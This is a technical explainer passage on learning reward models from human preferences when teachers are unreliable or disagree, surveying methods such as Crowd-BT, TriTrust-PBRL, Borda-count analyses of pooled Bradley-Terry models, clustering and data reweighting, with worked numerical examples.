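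Developers could check for inconsistency cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would catch people who answer at random, but they wouldn't separate people with no view from people whose view is still forming. To do that, developers would also have to vary the items' wording and difficulty. For questions like the reactor prompts, they could explain the facts to some annotators and see whether their scores become more consistent.

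## How can a system tell unreliable teachers from those who disagree?

Asking annotators the same question twice costs money, so researchers often judge their reliability more cheaply by measuring how much each one agrees with the others.

The idea goes back at least to 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. A simple version first treats the majority's answer to each question as correct. It scores each person against those answers, recomputes the answers with more weight on the people who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

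In 2013, Chen and colleagues adapted this to comparisons with a model called Crowd-BT. Annotator k has a probability q_k of reporting the answer that the Bradley–Terry model would give, and otherwise reports the opposite:

P(A over B) = q_k × σ(Δ) + (1 − q_k) × σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the gap in value between A and B, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry curve. Other researchers give each annotator their own reliability, β_k, so that the probability is σ(β_k × Δ). Crowd-BT allows for mistakes on even the easiest questions, much like the random answers Christiano and colleagues assumed, while the second model suits people who struggle with close calls. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole and Agarwal (2026) used this second kind of model to learn rewards and reliability together, and found that it held up well against workers who answer at random or give wrong answers on purpose.

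Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimating a reliability score for every annotator in two datasets of human preferences. The scores averaged 0.646 in MultiPref and ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 in HelpSteer2, and the researchers conclude that developers shouldn't treat all annotators alike. Some MultiPref annotators scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled very little. Someone who agrees with the consensus 70% of the time in the long run still has about a one in five chance of disagreeing with it on at least two of three comparisons. A sensible system would keep a newcomer's score near the average until it has more answers from them.

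### Trust that can fall below zero

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a system called TriTrust-PBRL that can learn to read a teacher's answers backwards. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning.) All teachers share one reward function R, and the probability that teacher k prefers A to B is

σ(α_k × ΔR)

where ΔR is the reward of A minus the reward of B. The trust value α_k works like β, except that it can be negative. A teacher with α = −1 picks the worse option as dependably as a teacher with α = 1 picks the better one.

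The system learns R and every α_k together, adjusting each number a little at a time to make the observed answers more probable. After each answer, the adjustment to α_k is proportional to

(y − σ(α_k × ΔR)) × ΔR

where y is 1 if the teacher chose A and 0 if they chose B. Suppose that A is better by 1 and a teacher's trust stands at 0.5, so the system expects them to pick A 62% of the time. If they actually pick it 90% of the time, the average adjustment is 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28, and trust rises. If they pick at random, it is −0.12, and trust falls towards zero. If they pick A only 30% of the time, it is −0.32, and trust keeps falling past zero. Each value settles where the expected rate matches the actual one, which is at 2.2, 0 and −0.85. The published system squeezes trust into the range from −1 to 1, which changes these sizes but not their signs.

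Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal also applies to a crowd. Reversing the signs of R and every α_k leaves each product α_k × ΔR unchanged, so the answers alone can't show which sign of R is right. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, once the scale of trust is fixed, the answers determine everything else that matters about R, provided the teachers' comparisons overlap enough to link every option and every teacher. But a system that chooses the reversed version will trust the saboteurs, invert the honest teachers' answers and train a robot to do the opposite of what the honest teachers want.

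TriTrust-PBRL in effect chooses between the two versions by vote. It starts with a reward of zero for everything and the same small positive trust in every teacher, so the first adjustments to R count all teachers equally and the larger side sets the direction. The system then raises its trust in teachers who agree with R, which reinforces that direction. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 200 runs for each mixture of simulated teachers and compared it with starting from large random rewards. The table gives the share of runs that found the right direction.

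| Simulated teachers | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, reversed and random teachers. Starting from zero, the system found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when the two were tied, and it failed when reversed teachers outnumbered reliable ones. Random teachers made little difference unless there were many of them and the numbers of reliable and reversed teachers were close.

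In the robot experiments, four simulated teachers compared pairs of behaviours, and no two teachers saw the same pair. The proof doesn't cover this case, in which only the neural network that computes R connects the teachers. With one reversed teacher among the four, TriTrust-PBRL still succeeded about 85% of the time at a sweeping task, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, weights all teachers equally and stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious individual answers, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best rival method scored 570. The gaps were smaller when the unreliable teacher answered at random, and the researchers acknowledge that the rival methods weren't designed for a teacher whose answers are consistently reversed.

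A reversed teacher was more useful than a random one. On a walking task with two reliable and two random teachers, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons if the fifth teacher was reversed, but only 263 if the fifth was also random. The same advantage appeared in three of the four pairs of mixtures that allow this comparison, but it had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. The system also needs to sharply reduce the influence of teachers it trusts less. Without an extra weight that does this, its score on the same task stalled at about 550, compared with 950 for the full version. A version that used Crowd-BT's formula levelled off at about 850 and then became unstable.

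### Choosing whom to ask

A system can also use differences in reliability to decide whom to consult. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that already knows each teacher's β. Before each question, the system calculates, for each teacher, the average error its beliefs would have after that teacher answered. It then asks the teacher for whom this error is smallest.

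A system can often learn more from a less reliable teacher than from the most reliable one. Suppose the system knows that A is better than B, but not whether by 1 or by 3. A perfect teacher picks A every time in either case. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the system can estimate the gap from how often they pick B.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the size of the differences in value matters. A system recommends AI conferences to a student who values papers on applications at 8, benchmarks at 5 and theory at 1. One conference offers 80% applications and 20% theory, averaging 6.6. Another offers 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, averaging 5.6. If the student valued applications at only 6, the second conference would have the higher average, 5.2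 to 5.0, though the student's ranking of the three kinds of paper would be the same.

Each day, the system either recommends a conference or spends the day asking one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. It plans several steps ahead, weighing the likely benefit of an answer against what it loses by asking. Freedman and colleagues ran it 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, for 1,000 steps each time. It earned more reward and learned the papers' values more accurately than methods that gather answers for a fixed period and then stop learning. When it could choose when to ask but not which professor, and was given one at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

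The comparison with fixed-period methods probably makes the method look better than it is, because they had to base their estimates on the middle one of three professors. One of the other two answered at random and the other was almost perfect, while the middle professor had a β of 0.01. That professor would choose applications over benchmarks 50.75% of the time if the gap were 3 and 50.25% if it were 1, and telling those rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers.

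Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which the teachers were COVID-19 tests that differed in accuracy and price. Only active selection both identified the best vaccine and reduced infections. But vaccinating people without ever testing them earned slightly more reward, probably because it saved the cost of the tests.

The method assumes that all the teachers share one reward function. If they don't, a system that chooses whom to ask may mistake a teacher who disagrees for an unreliable one and stop asking them. It would then never collect the answers that could correct the mistake.

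### When the odd one out means it

Because of the sign reversal, every saboteur in Hosseini and colleagues' simulations could equally have been an honest person with the opposite taste. Reversing someone's answers makes sense if they have mixed up the buttons for "better" and "worse", but not if they mean what they say.

Suppose ten annotators compare gentle replies with blunt ones. Seven choose the gentle reply 90% of the time. The other three sincerely prefer bluntness and choose the gentle reply 30% of the time. If the system assigns gentle replies a reward 1 higher than blunt ones, it estimates an α of 2.2 for the seven and −0.85 for the three.

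The annotators now compare a new pair of replies, and the system has to infer which is better by 1. Four of the seven choose the gentle reply, while the other three and all three dissenters choose the blunt one, so the blunt reply wins by six votes to four. In the system's calculation, a vote from one of the seven multiplies the odds of the option they chose by 9, while a dissenter's vote for the blunt reply multiplies the odds of the *gentle* one by 7/3. The votes of the seven put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the gentle reply, and the dissenters' votes raise them to about 114 to 1. If the system had counted each dissenter's vote towards the option they chose, with a weight of +0.85, the blunt reply would have been slightly ahead.

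Ignoring the dissenters would at least have kept the odds at 9 to 1. Giving them a negative weight makes the system more confident that they are wrong the more consistently they object.

The distortion also affects the reward function. Across all ten people, the gentle reply wins 72% of the time, so an ordinary reward model that treats everyone alike would put the gap in reward at 0.94. A signed model that fixes the trust of the seven at 1 puts the gap at 2.2, because the dissenters no longer moderate the result.

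A weight of zero can be just as misleading, because one number has to cover every topic. Someone who agrees with the consensus half the time may be answering at random, or may always agree with it about accuracy and never about tone. An annotator could agree with the consensus 30% of the time overall if a quarter of the questions concerned accuracy and they agreed on 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Their α would be −0.85 on every topic, so the system would reverse their answers about accuracy, which are nearly always right.

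Reliability estimates that vary with the question would help here. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Czempin and colleagues that learns how reliable each annotator is in each context. But the model's main version assumes that nobody is adversarial and doesn't let reliability go below zero, so on topics where an annotator dissents, it could ignore their view but not count it.

This mistake can also affect whole groups. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fitted one reward function to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations. They let each annotator's "rationality" depend on traits such as age, religion and familiarity with language models. Being 55 to 64 years old added 0.283 relative to the baseline group, having never married added 0.130, and being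 fluent in English added only 0.009. Liu and colleagues interpret these numbers as differences in the quality of people's judgement. Familiarity with language models, which added 0.203, might improve judgement, but it is harder to see why never having married would improve it, or why its effect would be 14 times that of fluency. A simpler explanation is that some groups' tastes are closer to the shared reward function than others'.

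### What separates error from dissent

A system has almost no way to tell unreliable teachers from those who disagree when the panel is small. If three annotators all hold the same view and each mislabels 10% of items by accident, they will split two against one on 27% of items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that such a split could reflect either a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post.

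Repeated questions are more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend them for finding annotators who have no view, but they can also measure lasting disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that

(disagreement between two annotators) − (one annotator's disagreement with themselves) = τ / 2

where τ is the part of the disagreement that persists, which is to say the variance between people's average answers when the two options score +1 and −1. In the crowd of seven and three, two randomly chosen people disagree about 40% of the time, but one person asked twice changes their answer only 25% of the time. In a crowd where everyone chooses the gentle reply 72% of the time, both figures are 40%. The votes look the same until someone repeats a question.

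This works only if people think through the question again each time. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a careless choice look like a lasting view. Even a lasting view can rest on a false belief, as with the diner who thought the lentils came with bacon.

Annotators can also check their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons for each item, including their own, without names. In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for an advertising insert, and the second was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction, citing the 5 or 6 cents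 in the text, but rejected that reasoning on review.

The annotators stood by 89% of their original explanations. Keeping only those explanations raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, and still left an average of 1.5 different labels per item. So some of the disagreement was error, but much of it remained after the annotators reconsidered. Some of them may have changed their minds because they read someone else's argument rather than because they noticed a mistake. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised agreement further, to 0.69, but that test would also remove sincere minority views.

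*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and accepts differences in degree, such as when one annotator rates two replies "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". That definition is too narrow to cover dissent, because both annotators in the example still think the same reply is better.

A system may also be able to recognize dissenters by their agreement with one another. Suppose two annotators each depart from the consensus on 70% of yes-or-no questions. They will give the same answer 58% of the time if they depart independently, and far more often if they share a view.

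*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) looks for this kind of pattern. The method measures how each pair of users' votes vary together, then weights each user according to the main direction of that variation (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). In simulated crowds that shared a goal, the weighted vote beat a simple majority in about 90% of cases, usually by up to 4 percentage points. In another simulation, 11 users wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, a threshold near zero separated the two groups' weights. In a larger crowd, split 110 to 40, the method correctly identified two groups and recovered each group's preferences with an error of about 1% or less.

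After 100,000 steps, the method could no longer identify the minority. By then the robot had learned to do both things well, so the two groups liked the same behaviour. A developer who looks for minority views only in a well-trained system's outputs may miss people whose values would matter in harder cases. The method also needs every user to judge every pair, and Chhan and colleagues have tested it only on simulated users.

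Chhan and colleagues can use the same positive and negative weights to treat a minority as unreliable or as people who disagree. If they use the weights to combine everyone's votes, they reverse the votes of people with negative weights, as in TriTrust-PBRL. If they use them to sort people into groups, they can identify the minority and give it its own reward model. The technique came from earlier work on detecting cartels, small groups that try to steer a result. Chhan and colleagues broadened the term to cover any minority that consistently differs, since votes alone don't reveal motives.

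Agreement among dissenters doesn't show that they are right about the facts, because people who misread the same instruction or believe the same rumour will also agree with one another. To check for such shared errors, developers can mix in questions whose answers they know independently, such as which of two replies contains a false date. An annotator who catches the errors but prefers blunt replies is evidently paying attention, and the system has no good reason to reverse their votes. Such questions would also settle the overall sign of R without relying on a majority, a purpose for which Hosseini and colleagues suggest outside anchors. But developers can't write an answer key for how blunt a reply should be.

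### Do experts agree?

If disagreement came mostly from a lack of skill, experts should agree much more. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, each rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages, scoring eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

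The raters agreed poorly on all eight qualities. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and these ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. Disagreement was only 0.14 of a point larger for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than for responses about ADHD.

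Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on boundaries, while Rater A averaged 3.8. A system that inferred trust from the ratings would learn almost nothing from C's scores because they hardly varied, and it might well treat C like someone who gives the same score without reading. In an interview, C explained that a response deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. Rater A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

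Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies: A put safety first, B cared most about whether someone would go on to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The interviews support this, but they took place after the ratings, when people may describe their reasons as neater than they were. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected explanations along with each label partly to avoid that problem. Jafari and colleagues also interpret C's high scores for harm to mean that C found the responses more dangerous, but if 5 is best on every scale, C found them safer than the others did.

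Asking psychiatrists to compare responses would also avoid some of this disagreement, since two psychiatrists would still pick the same response from any pair if one was always a point harsher than the other. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how closely a second rating would have matched the first.

Developers could easily test C's explanation by adding the missing reminder to half of the responses and asking C to rate them again. If the scores rise sharply, C was applying a consistent standard that the original responses almost never met, and a system could learn it. The developers would still have to decide whether to adopt C's standard or A's.

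## What does a system learn when its teachers want different things?

Developers who train one reward model on all three psychiatrists' ratings also choose whose standard to use, even if they don't mean to. The training procedure combines conflicting answers into a single ranking, and another procedure could produce a different ranking from the same answers. How much this matters depends on whether the teachers have the same preferences but make mistakes, or want different things.

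### Teachers who share a taste

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study the easier case, in which the teachers want similar things. A reward function in their model is a list of weights on features, such as speed and comfort. Each teacher's weights are a noisy copy of a common set, and each teacher acts optimally according to their own weights. The goal is to learn the common reward function. To justify this goal, the researchers draw on the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar. Speakers of a language share its rules but break them when distracted, and people may share moral rules in the same way.

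A crowd shows a learner only the middle of the group, but here the middle is what the learner wants to know.

The learner records how much of each feature the teachers produce on average, then looks for a way of behaving that produces the same amounts. Reward is a weighted sum of features, so two ways of behaving that produce the same amounts earn the same reward whatever the weights. The learner therefore does about as well, by the common taste, as someone who picks a teacher at random and copies them throughout, without having to work out the weights. Two well-known IRL algorithms already match features in this way.

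Copying a random teacher works fairly well if the noise is small. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a limit on how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible, and this limit grows with the noise and the number of features. Some shortfall remains even with unlimited teachers, because each teacher acts on slightly wrong weights and the learner copies their mistakes.

For example, suppose dishes differ in richness and freshness, and the common taste gives both a weight of 1. A balanced plate has 1 unit of each, so it is worth 2. Steak has 2 units of richness and −0.9 of freshness, and a salad has the reverse, so each is worth 1.1. If the diners' own weights vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, about a third of them order each dish. The average order is then worth 1.4 by the common taste, although everyone could have had the balanced plate, which is worth 2.

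Noothigattu and colleagues use three options of this kind to prove that a learner can't always do better. They add two more features, on which a different option is the balanced one. One option is best if the common taste depends only on the original features, and another is best if it depends only on the new ones. The teachers split into thirds either way, so the learner can't tell which option is best even from unlimited observations. Whatever a learner does with this data, there is some common taste under which it does no better than copying a random teacher. The result surprised the researchers, who had tried hard to prove the opposite.

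In randomly generated problems with only one decision, the most popular option is very likely to be the best. Even when it isn't, a learner can sometimes identify the best option. Suppose diners split evenly between steak and salad, and almost nobody orders the balanced plate. If their shared taste favoured richness, steak would outsell salad. The even split suggests that people value both features about equally, and if they like both at all, the balanced plate is best. Noothigattu and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that searches for the shared weights most likely to produce the observed split. With 500 simulated teachers, it usually found the best option even when hardly any of them chose it. The algorithm handles only single decisions and assumes the noise follows a normal distribution.

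Asking the diners to compare dishes in pairs would also help. In the example, 66% would prefer the balanced plate to the steak and 66% would prefer it to the salad, though only a third would order it from the full menu. This fits Larian and colleagues' finding that an unlimited supply of comparisons reveals more than demonstrations do. Comparisons work less well when people's tastes differ.

### One reward model for conflicting tastes

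*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a standard reward model learns from people who disagree. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but is not part of the reward model's input. When developers pool everyone's comparisons, the annotator's identity is hidden context.

They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The reason lies in how the fitting works. At the best fit, every option a satisfies

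Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ P(a beats c)

where both sums run over a's rivals c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Raising r(a) raises the predicted wins, so an option with more actual wins ends up with a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward model that can give any option any reward.

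Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The fitted model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to each of its rivals. It predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. Because the model gives each reply only one number, it can't reproduce all three win rates, and it assigns B a higher reward than A because every annotator prefers B to C.

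If annotators had never seen C, A would have come first, even though C is nobody's favourite. A would also come first if developers showed A and B together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The choice of comparisons can therefore change the ranking without anyone changing their mind. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning as collective decision-making, that systems like this apply a voting rule whether or not their designers acknowledge it.

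### Comparisons and strength of feeling

B may still be the better choice. Suppose the 60% value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. B then averages 9.4 and A only 6. If instead the 60% value B at only 1 and the 40% value A at 8, A averages 9.2 and B 4.6. Each person ranks the options the same way in both cases, so if people always choose what they prefer, they give exactly the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone.

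Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on university admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while the rest value it at 20. Its average value is 3.2, but only 20% of users prefer a reply that includes it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

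Borda count does poorly here because it counts only how many options each person ranks below a reply, not how much better the reply is for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage, since a system that gave extra weight to the strongest feelings could end up serving the most extreme people. They also note that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value when people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. The Pell Grant information breaks this condition because users disagree about it far more than about most replies.

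Siththaranjan and colleagues detect this kind of disagreement by training a reward model that gives each reply a range of rewards instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The model accounted for 53% of the variation in reward on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness half alone and 77% on the harmlessness half, so it had detected the conflict.

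They then tried prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Ranking replies by the low end of their range of scores cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%. This method scores a reply according to the people who like it least. That is sensible when an answer might be dangerous, but for a question of tone it would favour a reply that nobody minds over one that most people love and a few dislike.

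### The average answer and the average taste

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares a pooled model, which picks each answer with its fitted probability, with a system that selects an annotator at random for every question and gives the answer that person would choose. The paper proves that both systems have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare, assuming that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features and that users ask the same mix of questions that annotators saw.

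With the three replies above, a random annotator asked about each pair equally often would choose A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. The fitted model chooses them in the same proportions overall, although it gets the individual pairs wrong. This is consistent with the Borda count result, which concerns the order of the rewards. A system that picks the reply with the highest reward will always give B, while one that follows the fitted probabilities will vary its replies much as a random annotator would.

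Either way, the training averages people's answers, which can give a different result from averaging their tastes. Suppose one person values a formal reply 4 units more than a casual one, and three people value the casual reply 1 unit more. On average, the four value the formal reply 0.25 units more. But under Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, the first person chooses the formal reply 98% of the time and the others choose it 27% of the time. The formal reply therefore wins only 45% of comparisons, and the pooled model favours the casual one. Past a certain point, a stronger preference hardly changes how often someone picks their favourite, so it has little further effect on the pooled win rate.

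A developer who knows which annotator gave each answer can correct for this. If the person who likes formality supplied 41% of the answers instead of 25%, the formal reply would win 56% of comparisons, which matches the average taste. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training can recover any weighted average of people's tastes if each annotator is given the right weight on each question. If every annotator counts equally on every question, training can fit at most one set of weights exactly, and those weights usually don't produce the average.

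However, the correction depends on knowing how strongly each person feels, and someone who picks the formal reply 98% of the time may have only a mild preference but answer carefully. A developer who mistakes consistency for strong feeling will give careful people's preferences too much weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated people's tastes from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, driverless-car dilemmas and chatbot replies. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, both the pooled model and a model that maximised average welfare left some worse off than random answers would have. When the researchers required everyone's losses to stay below a limit, average welfare fell, mostly because of a small number of people whose tastes were hard to accommodate. The exact amounts mean little because the estimates reduced each reply to 15 features, but any single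 model will disappoint somebody if people want opposite things.

### A reward model for each group

Developers can avoid some of this by training more than one model. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes an algorithm that sorts annotators into clusters and fits a reward model to each cluster's choices. It assigns each annotator to the cluster whose model makes their past choices most probable. In the example with three replies, two clusters would separate the 60% from the 40%. The system could then give A to users who resemble the first group and B to users who resemble the second.

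The system now tries to learn the preferences of the user's group instead of those of the whole population. This assumes that people fall into a few groups whose members have similar tastes, and that the system can tell which group a new user belongs to.

Shashidhar and colleagues tried a version of this on 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a network to describe each person's preferences with a list of numbers, then split the people into two groups by how similar their lists were. The pooled model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of held-out comparisons, and the two group models did so in 53.2% and 52.7%. All three were barely better than chance, and the researchers don't report how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training. The groups may also be unstable, because the pairs of people the researchers singled out as most alike changed when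 the lists contained 16 numbers instead of 8. The experiment provides almost no evidence for or against clustering. Chhan and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging, but every simulated user in them judged every pair.

Clustering also leaves each model with fewer people to learn from. The formula for watching n people, σ_r² + (σ_r² + σ_o²)/n, shows when clustering is worthwhile. Suppose σ_r is 1.13 across the crowd and 0.5 within the target's group. The table gives the variance of the resulting evidence about the target's taste, so lower is better.

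| Teachers | Many answers from each (σ_o = 0.3) | Few answers from each (σ_o = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people from the whole crowd | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 people from the target's group | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 people from the target's group | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Three like-minded people are much more informative than a hundred others if the learner knows their tastes well, but less so if it has only a few answers from each of the three. A learner that can't get more answers would do best to start from the average of the hundred and move closer to the average of the three the more evidence it has about them.

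### Adapting to one person

A cluster can also be as small as a single user. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on comparisons from many people. The transformer then reads a few comparisons from someone new and predicts that person's next choice without retraining. The goal is to model the new person's preferences, and the other people's comparisons serve mainly to teach the network how to infer tastes from choices.

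Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of this network makes errors that never go away, however many comparisons it is given. It averages the new person's choices, then multiplies the average by fixed numbers learned in training. Suppose there is one feature, and count each choice as +1 or −1. Someone who values the feature at 1 has an average choice of 0.46, and someone who values it at 4 has an average of 0.96. The second person's taste is four times as strong, but their average choice is only about twice as large. If the network's multiplier is right for the first person, it will put the second person's taste at about 2.1 instead of 4.

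The researchers' proof covers only the simple network, so it doesn't support their conclusion that comparisons alone can't be enough even for a more powerful one. They assume that people choose by the Boltzmann rule, under which an average of 0.96 corresponds to exactly one strength of taste. A network that could learn the curve relating the two would recover the strength of taste from the average.

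Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard psychological model of decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, the difference in reward between two options equals

½ × average choice / average response time

The person with the weaker taste takes an average of 0.23 in the model's units of time, and the other takes 0.12. The formula then gives the correct tastes of 1 and 4, and the network needs only simple arithmetic to use it.

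In simulations with a kind of person missing from the training data, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, from 69% to 88%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get a random food from the pair they chose. After 16 examples from unfamiliar people, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. After four examples, it was 58.1% without them and 60.5% with them.

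The food test was easier than it sounds because participants had already rated every food and the network received their ratings. It had to learn only how they weighed the better food in a pair against the worse one. Chatbot users don't rate replies in advance. Their response times also depend on how long the replies are and how fast they read, so a slow answer may not mean a weak preference.

### Weighting data by what it does for a target

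Clustering and personalisation both give weight to people, but a developer can also weight individual comparisons. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a large, mixed training set and a small, carefully chosen target set. They fit a reward model by minimising

Σ w_i × (error on comparison i)

where w_i is the weight of comparison i in the training set. Every weight starts at 1. After training, the method calculates how a slight increase in each weight would have changed the model's errors on the target set. It raises the weights that would have reduced those errors, lowers the others, to zero if necessary, and trains again.

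Driss and colleagues used about 155,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. One of their target sets contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, judged by qualified annotators or checked against correct answers. On similar comparisons held out for testing, weighting lowered the model's error from 0.663 to 0.557, roughly equivalent to raising the probability it gave the preferred reply from 52% to 57%. Guessing would give an error of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful about this target.

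The method also worked with bad data. The researchers mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to disrupt it, and weighting repaired the damage in almost every mixture. In another test, they added 110,000 judgements by the AI model Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones. Without weights, the combined data gave no better results than the human data alone, but with weights it gave better results than either source alone.

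A comparison loses weight if it makes the model worse at predicting the target set, whether it comes from a careless annotator or from one with different tastes. Weights can't fall below zero, so the method never treats a dissenter's answer as evidence for the opposite preference.

### What unlike people can still teach

Driss and colleagues' weights measure how useful a comparison is for the target, not how closely the person who made it resembles the target. In the example with three replies, the two groups disagree about A, but everyone prefers B to C. If B is better because C contains a factual error, comparisons from the 40% can help a system learn to spot such errors for the 60%. Strict clustering would discard those comparisons, while a method that weights each comparison by its effect could keep them.

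Giving each person a single relevance weight works well when people differ on most of what the system has to learn, or when the system can only copy their choices. When people differ on only a few features, a single weight wastes evidence about the features they agree on. A vegan shouldn't copy a steak eater's order, but should take note if the steak eater sends back a side dish because it is cold. Collette and colleagues' participants and Filos and colleagues' artificial driver could learn from teachers unlike them because they kept what they learned about the world separate from what they learned about the teachers' goals.

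A reward model could learn from everyone which features a reply has, such as accuracy or bluntness, and learn only from the relevant people how much those features matter. The separation isn't perfect, because people with different values may also disagree about what counts as accurate. But it would let a small group benefit from a large dataset without having the majority's tastes applied to them.

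Weighting toward a target set also makes the choice of that set very important. Developers can check the target answers for mathematics, but for tone or politics, the target set reflects the judgement of whoever supplied it. If the developers of the admissions chatbot drew their target set from their usual customers, 80% of it would come from well-off students, and the method would tend to give less weight to comparisons that favour the Pell Grant information. A test on held-out comparisons from the same customers would then show that the reward model had improved.

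## How should a learner read choices that are meant to teach it?

Developers who assemble a target set by hand choose each example for what a system will learn from it. People often do the same when they know someone is watching. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of a cook teaching a beginner, who might make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands thoroughly after touching raw chicken, to show that it mustn't contaminate other food.

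Good examples also rule out wrong ideas. Someone explaining even numbers could list "2, 2, 2" or "2, 18, 202". Both lists are correct, but a learner who sees the first will probably think "even" means "the number 2".

Most of the models described so far assume that people choose what they want, apart from some errors. A helpful teacher may instead choose an option that is slightly worse for them because the learner can infer much more from it.

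### A game with a shared payoff

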